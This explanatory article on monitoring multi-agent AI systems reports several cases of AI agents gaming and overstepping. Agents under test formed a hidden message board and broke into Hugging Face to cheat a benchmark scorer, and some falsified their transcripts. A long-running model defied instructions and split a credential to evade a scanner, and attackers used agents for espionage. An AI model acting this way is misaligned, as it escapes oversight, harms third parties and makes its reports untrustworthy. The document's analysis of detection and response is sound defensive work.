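In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. Several monitors raised alarms before and after the break-in, so the case is a rare example of what happens after an alarm outside a benchmark. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so the case is better evidence about monitoring inside an AI developer than about monitoring in ordinary business systems.

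OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. But about 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it.

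### Who noticed what, and when

OpenAI published its own account, the *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, in August 2026. The break-in took place from 11 to 13 July.

| Date | Signal | Who noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A scan of other machines on the research network | A security monitoring tool, then on-call staff | Linked the scan to ExploitGym and a message board, and let the run continue |
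| 4–5 July | Failure of a shared software service under heavy agent traffic | Monitoring systems, then incident responders | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| By 16 July | Related security signals at Hugging Face | Hugging Face's anomaly detection | Disclosed the incident publicly |
| 19 July | Unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | OpenAI's security monitoring tool | Began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |

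The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. The on-call staff traced it to the right evaluation but advised that the run did not have to stop. In early July, the leaders responsible for detection and response were unaware of the message board, although an internal team had seen agents using one in May. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. In both accounts, OpenAI had alarms but did not act on them effectively, much like the agents in Wang and colleagues' failed runs.

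The alarm on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, but OpenAI only began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents did more damage by reading 956 stored secrets, including access keys, and gaining full control of one of OpenAI's servers.

Hugging Face had detected the attack by then. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system in which a language model sorts security signals, and says that the correlation between those signals revealed the break-in. This was a success for a deployed anomaly detector, but one case gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. OpenAI connected its agents to the incident on 20 July, after it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company.

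### What a monitor of the agents could have used

OpenAI had not planned any connections between these agents, so a graph detector that relied on the planned topology would have had nothing to analyse. The actual traffic was conspicuous, though. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had joined and posted over a thousand messages. The agents needed the shared service only to install software, so counting how many were writing to it might have exposed the board. This check is easy to propose in hindsight and would need testing on ordinary runs.

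The activity was concentrated in tasks the agents could not solve. In OpenAI's internal tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. A long run without progress therefore deserves closer monitoring, even if each step looks normal.

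Some of the agents also tried to falsify their own transcripts. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed to disguise tool use affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. The two findings may concern different records. A monitor can guard against such tampering by comparing an agent's transcript with logs from the systems the agent acts on.

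METR's figures are estimates. Its investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data were also missing some of the communication. They did not examine OpenAI's response, so the dates and decisions in the table come mainly from OpenAI's account.

### Pausing unless the alarm is false

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning and tool use to training and evaluation runs for its most advanced models. Earlier monitoring had concentrated on its employees' use of coding agents. The company is also adding decoys that should reveal an intruder and tools for stopping every run of a given type.

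OpenAI also changed its response rules and now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

This reverses the default that applied on 27 June. The staff knew the alert was not a false alarm, so under the new rule they should have paused the run. On 19 July, a one-hour response would have stopped the agents at about 13:03, before they read the secrets or took over the server. Both conclusions assume the alerts would have counted as serious enough.

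An hour is short compared with the almost 13 hours that the agents in the Hugging Face attack took to get from one compromised process to control over several groups of machines. But it is far too long for the contract theft, which took 46 seconds, so in that case a monitor has to hold the email before notifying anyone.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also tested a system in which a second model reviews certain tool calls before they run, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Both claims concern an incident that OpenAI had already studied closely. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for either system, and a monitor that paged the team about every run would also have given more than a day's warning.

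### An espionage campaign made of ordinary requests

In an earlier case, the attackers controlled the orchestrator themselves. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them.

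The attackers' software divided each operation into technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking a password, and assigned them to separate agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

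The campaign's sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the campaign made several requests a second, a pace no human operator could have kept up. Anthropic cites this as proof of automation but does not say what signal or threshold raised the alarm. The company spent the next ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the affected organisations.

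Anthropic also does not say how long the campaign had been running before it was noticed, or how many legitimate security testers its detectors flag. The second number matters because a tester sends many of the same requests as an attacker. A detector could catch every such campaign and still be unusable if it cut off most legitimate testers.

### Restoring access to a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked for long periods on employees' tasks. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack. The model spent an hour finding a way to publish them publicly on GitHub because the benchmark's instructions called for it. In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions, and a scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access credential. The model then split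 the credential into fragments to get around the scanner.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm is false. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, then restored limited access.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to end every process the model had permission to end, which failed only because it timed out. If OpenAI had rated the command by its likely effect, the severity might have been higher. The replays also did not always reproduce the original behaviour, which makes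 before-and-after comparisons less certain.

OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but that applies only to this use of the model. The post appeared on 20 July, the same day OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. That attack took place during evaluations with different safeguards.

The three accounts give dates, examples and responses, but no error rates:

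| Case | Evidence that monitoring worked | Information needed to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's claim that its current monitor would have given over a day's warning | Detection and false-alarm rates; results on harmless runs |
| Espionage campaign | Anthropic detected and disrupted a real operation | Detection and false-alarm rates; time from first misuse to detection |
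| Long-running model | More misaligned actions caught in replays; no serious circumvention seen since | Detection and false-alarm rates; number of replays and of needless interruptions |

OpenAI says that the first version of its long-run monitor was deliberately conservative and that it has been tuning the system to interrupt users less. This implies that needless interruptions were common enough to matter, but it doesn't show how common they were.

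### Measurements and product claims

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) does report error rates, though from an experiment. Its detector learns only from healthy runs. It uses echo-state networks, which are recurrent networks with fixed random connections, and adds up small deviations over time until the total triggers an alarm. On 2,823 runs with four language models, it caught 71% of failures with the false-alarm rate limited to 5%. If 5% of a company's runs failed and the same rates held, about 43% of the alarms would point to real failures.

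Vendors' product descriptions are harder to use. VentureBeat reports that Percival, a monitoring agent from Patronus AI, can detect more than 20 types of failure. Salesforce says its Agent Health Monitoring, launched in beta, alerts customers to "silent failures" such as rising error rates and delays. These statements describe what each product looks for, but a buyer would still need to know how often it finds a real failure and how often it interrupts a good run, preferably from a trial on the buyer's own logs.

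Some of those logs may be missing. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include companies and research groups, found in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that current agent frameworks do not consistently produce the records companies need for monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen similarly conclude that there is not yet mature infrastructure for monitoring agents at the scale at which they are deployed. Srikumar works at Partnership on AI, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

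### How sure to be before intervening

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends stronger monitoring when an agent's actions have high stakes, when they are hard to reverse, and when the agent has a lot of freedom, for example to choose its own tools or keep memories between sessions. It classes sending a message, deleting data and making a payment as irreversible, and work in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) as reversible. As the Hugging Face case shows, work in a sandbox is reversible only as long as the agents stay inside it.

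The same factors determine how certain an operator should be before acting on an alarm. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is right, *L* the loss that a response would prevent, and *C* the cost of responding to a false alarm. Responding is worthwhile on average if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose a leaked contract would cost the film company $50,000, and holding a legitimate email until someone checks it costs $20. Holding the email is worthwhile if the chance of a theft is above 0.04%. Shutting down the email agent for a day might cost $10,000 in lost work, so it would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 17%. In the earlier example of 10 attacks in 10,000 runs, 1.7% of CASPIAN's alarms would be right, which is enough to justify holding an email but not shutting down the agent.

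A brief pause is usually the least disruptive response, and the operator can end it at any time. However, an agent that resumes after an hour may act on outdated information, so the system should have it reread important values first. A pause between two linked actions can also leave work half finished, for instance when an agent has cancelled an order but not yet placed the replacement.

Quarantine cuts an agent off from the others. The operator can restore the connection later, but a chain stops without that agent's work. Other agents can also still read the messages and files that the quarantined agent has already shared. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found and used material that earlier agents had left in shared storage. So the operator also has to isolate whatever the quarantined agent wrote.

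Blocking a tool affects every agent that needs it, so a narrow block is usually better. The film company could block emails to outside addresses and leave internal email working. But a block may not last if the agents keep the same goal. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI closed off the routes it knew about, and it resumed its tests on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, the agents had internet access and a new message board.

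Returning to a checkpoint is a rollback like TrajAD's, so the agent may repeat its mistake. After a false alarm, the agents only have to repeat some work, as long as they have not acted on anything outside the system. A rollback can't undo the effects of outside actions. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission from the model that published its results on GitHub, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries.

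A person can recognise a legitimate exception that no detector has learned, such as the lawyer's request. But people can also make the wrong decision when they have the evidence they need, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June. They also have limited time, and Partnership on AI warns that a badly calibrated monitor can overwhelm them, so a request for review needs a default for when nobody answers. For an irreversible action, the default should be to keep waiting.

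### Restricting a tool in stages

A monitor can lower its trust in a tool in stages, rather than either trusting it completely or blocking it. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) proposes such a scheme for mobile phone networks. The researchers work for Ericsson, which makes network equipment.

In one example, one company's agent uses another company's tool to adjust antennas. After a faulty update, the tool starts recommending settings outside the approved range. Its owner notices and limits it to low-risk work, but the first company never learns of this, and its agent keeps following the bad recommendations.

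Under the proposed scheme, the owner's system records the tool's level of trust in a standard format and notifies every company that uses the tool. The level falls further if the violations continue. A restricted tool must go through a period of monitored use before it regains full trust. Restricting a tool early is less disruptive under this scheme because the tool can keep doing low-risk work while the operator gathers evidence.

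When a restricted tool loses trust, the tools that depend on it lose trust too, but less at each step. With a damping factor of one half, for example, a drop of 0.8 in one tool's trust would lower trust by 0.4 in a tool that relies on it and by 0.2 in the next. Without damping, one faulty tool could lead to restrictions across the whole network. Finally, the system searches for settings and services that the restricted tool influenced before its restriction, since these may need to be reversed.

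Sharma and colleagues estimate the spread of damage as *B₀* × (1 + *rt*), where *B₀* is the number of items affected at first, *r* is how often agents call the tool and *t* is the time from the fault until they stop. If the tool affects one service at first and agents call it 10 times an hour, 31 services are affected after three hours. If a notification arrives in under a second, the number stays close to one. However, this calculation counts only the time needed to deliver the notification. The tool's owner must first detect the fault, which may take much longer. The evaluation used simulated networks, so it does not show how often a real monitor would restrict a healthy tool.

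### Repairing a run without starting again

Restarting a run after an alarm discards correct work along with the error. *Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to keep the correct work. Before the run, a language model works out which results the task requires, what conditions each must meet and which depend on others. During the run, the system checks each result against its conditions before other agents use it.

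In one example, a user asks for a family trip with a budget of $3,000. The agents choose lodging for $2,880 and transport for $720. Each choice is valid on its own, but together they exceed the budget by $600. Dittany can keep the route and the transport and ask for new lodging that costs no more than $2,280. If an agent had instead returned an incomplete list of hotels, Dittany would repeat that step, because the agent already had the information it needed.

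Sun and colleagues tested the system on 9,000 tasks in 30 applications and compared it with four other recovery methods and with no repair.

| Method | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| No repair | 58.0% |
| Dittany | 84.8% |
| Reflexion (the agent criticises its work and tries again) | 63.5% |
| Iterative Rollback (the system restores an earlier state and reruns the rest) | 58.2% |
| AgentTether | 50.4% |
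| SupervisorAgent (another agent gives corrections) | 48.4% |

Rollback was hardly better than no repair, and two of the methods made the results worse, so operators should test the response to an alarm as carefully as they test the detector. Dittany used about 18% more tokens than no repair but 13% fewer than Iterative Rollback.

In testing, Dittany detected failures with 88% precision and 79% recall. Without repair, 42% of tasks gave incorrect results. If failures were equally common in the detection test, the false-alarm rate was about 8%. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, only about 35% of alarms would be correct in a system where 5% of runs failed. A false alarm may do less harm when it triggers a repair than when it triggers quarantine, because it usually just adds some work, but a needless repair could also replace a correct result with a wrong one.

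To correct the wrong film price, this approach would repeat the research agent's step and keep the purchase volume, which does not depend on the price. The analyst agent would then recalculate the cost. The approach would work less well for the contract theft if the system accepted the planted line as a genuine requirement, because the system would then treat sending the contract as part of the task.

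### Which alarm stops the email

In the film task, the company should stop any email to an outside address and treat every other alarm as a reason to repeat a step or ask for a review.

| Alarm | Response |
|---|---|
| The email agent is about to write to an outside address | Hold the email until a person releases it |
| The research agent's price differs from the one on the web page | Repeat the research step; ask for a review if the prices still differ |
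| The price matches the page but is far from past prices | Send the internal recommendation with a warning and ask purchasing to check it |
| The analyst agent opens the contracts folder, but no outside email follows | Ask for a review after the run |
| The anomaly score is high, but no outside email follows | Ask for a review after the run |

The company can apply the first rule without an anomaly score. None of the 200 past runs included an outside email, so the true rate of such emails is probably below 1.5%, or less than one false hold a year for a weekly task. The company could also review every run that opens the contracts folder. Four of the 200 runs did, which works out to about one review a year. The same hold should apply to other ways of sending data out, such as a web form that the research agent can fill in.

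A recommendation can go to the purchasing team with a warning because a second email can correct it if it is wrong. If the company later lets an agent cancel suppliers by itself, the cancellation should also wait for approval.

Staff also use the email agent to write to suppliers, and holding all of those emails would take too much time. The harness could hold a supplier email only if the run has opened a confidential file, the address is not on the approved list, or the anomaly score exceeds a low threshold. Under these rules, the harness would still hold the lawyer's email to outside counsel until the lawyer confirmed the request.

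Whoever reviews a held email should see the recipient, the attachment and the source of the request. The agents' explanation is not enough, because the research agent described the planted instruction in its note as a supplier's requirement. The reviewer can use the links in the trace to follow the request back to the white text on the web page. The company can then reject the email, block the page and discard the note, but keep the price and the purchase volume once someone has checked them. It should also search the traces of earlier runs for visits to the same page, in case a contract has already gone out.
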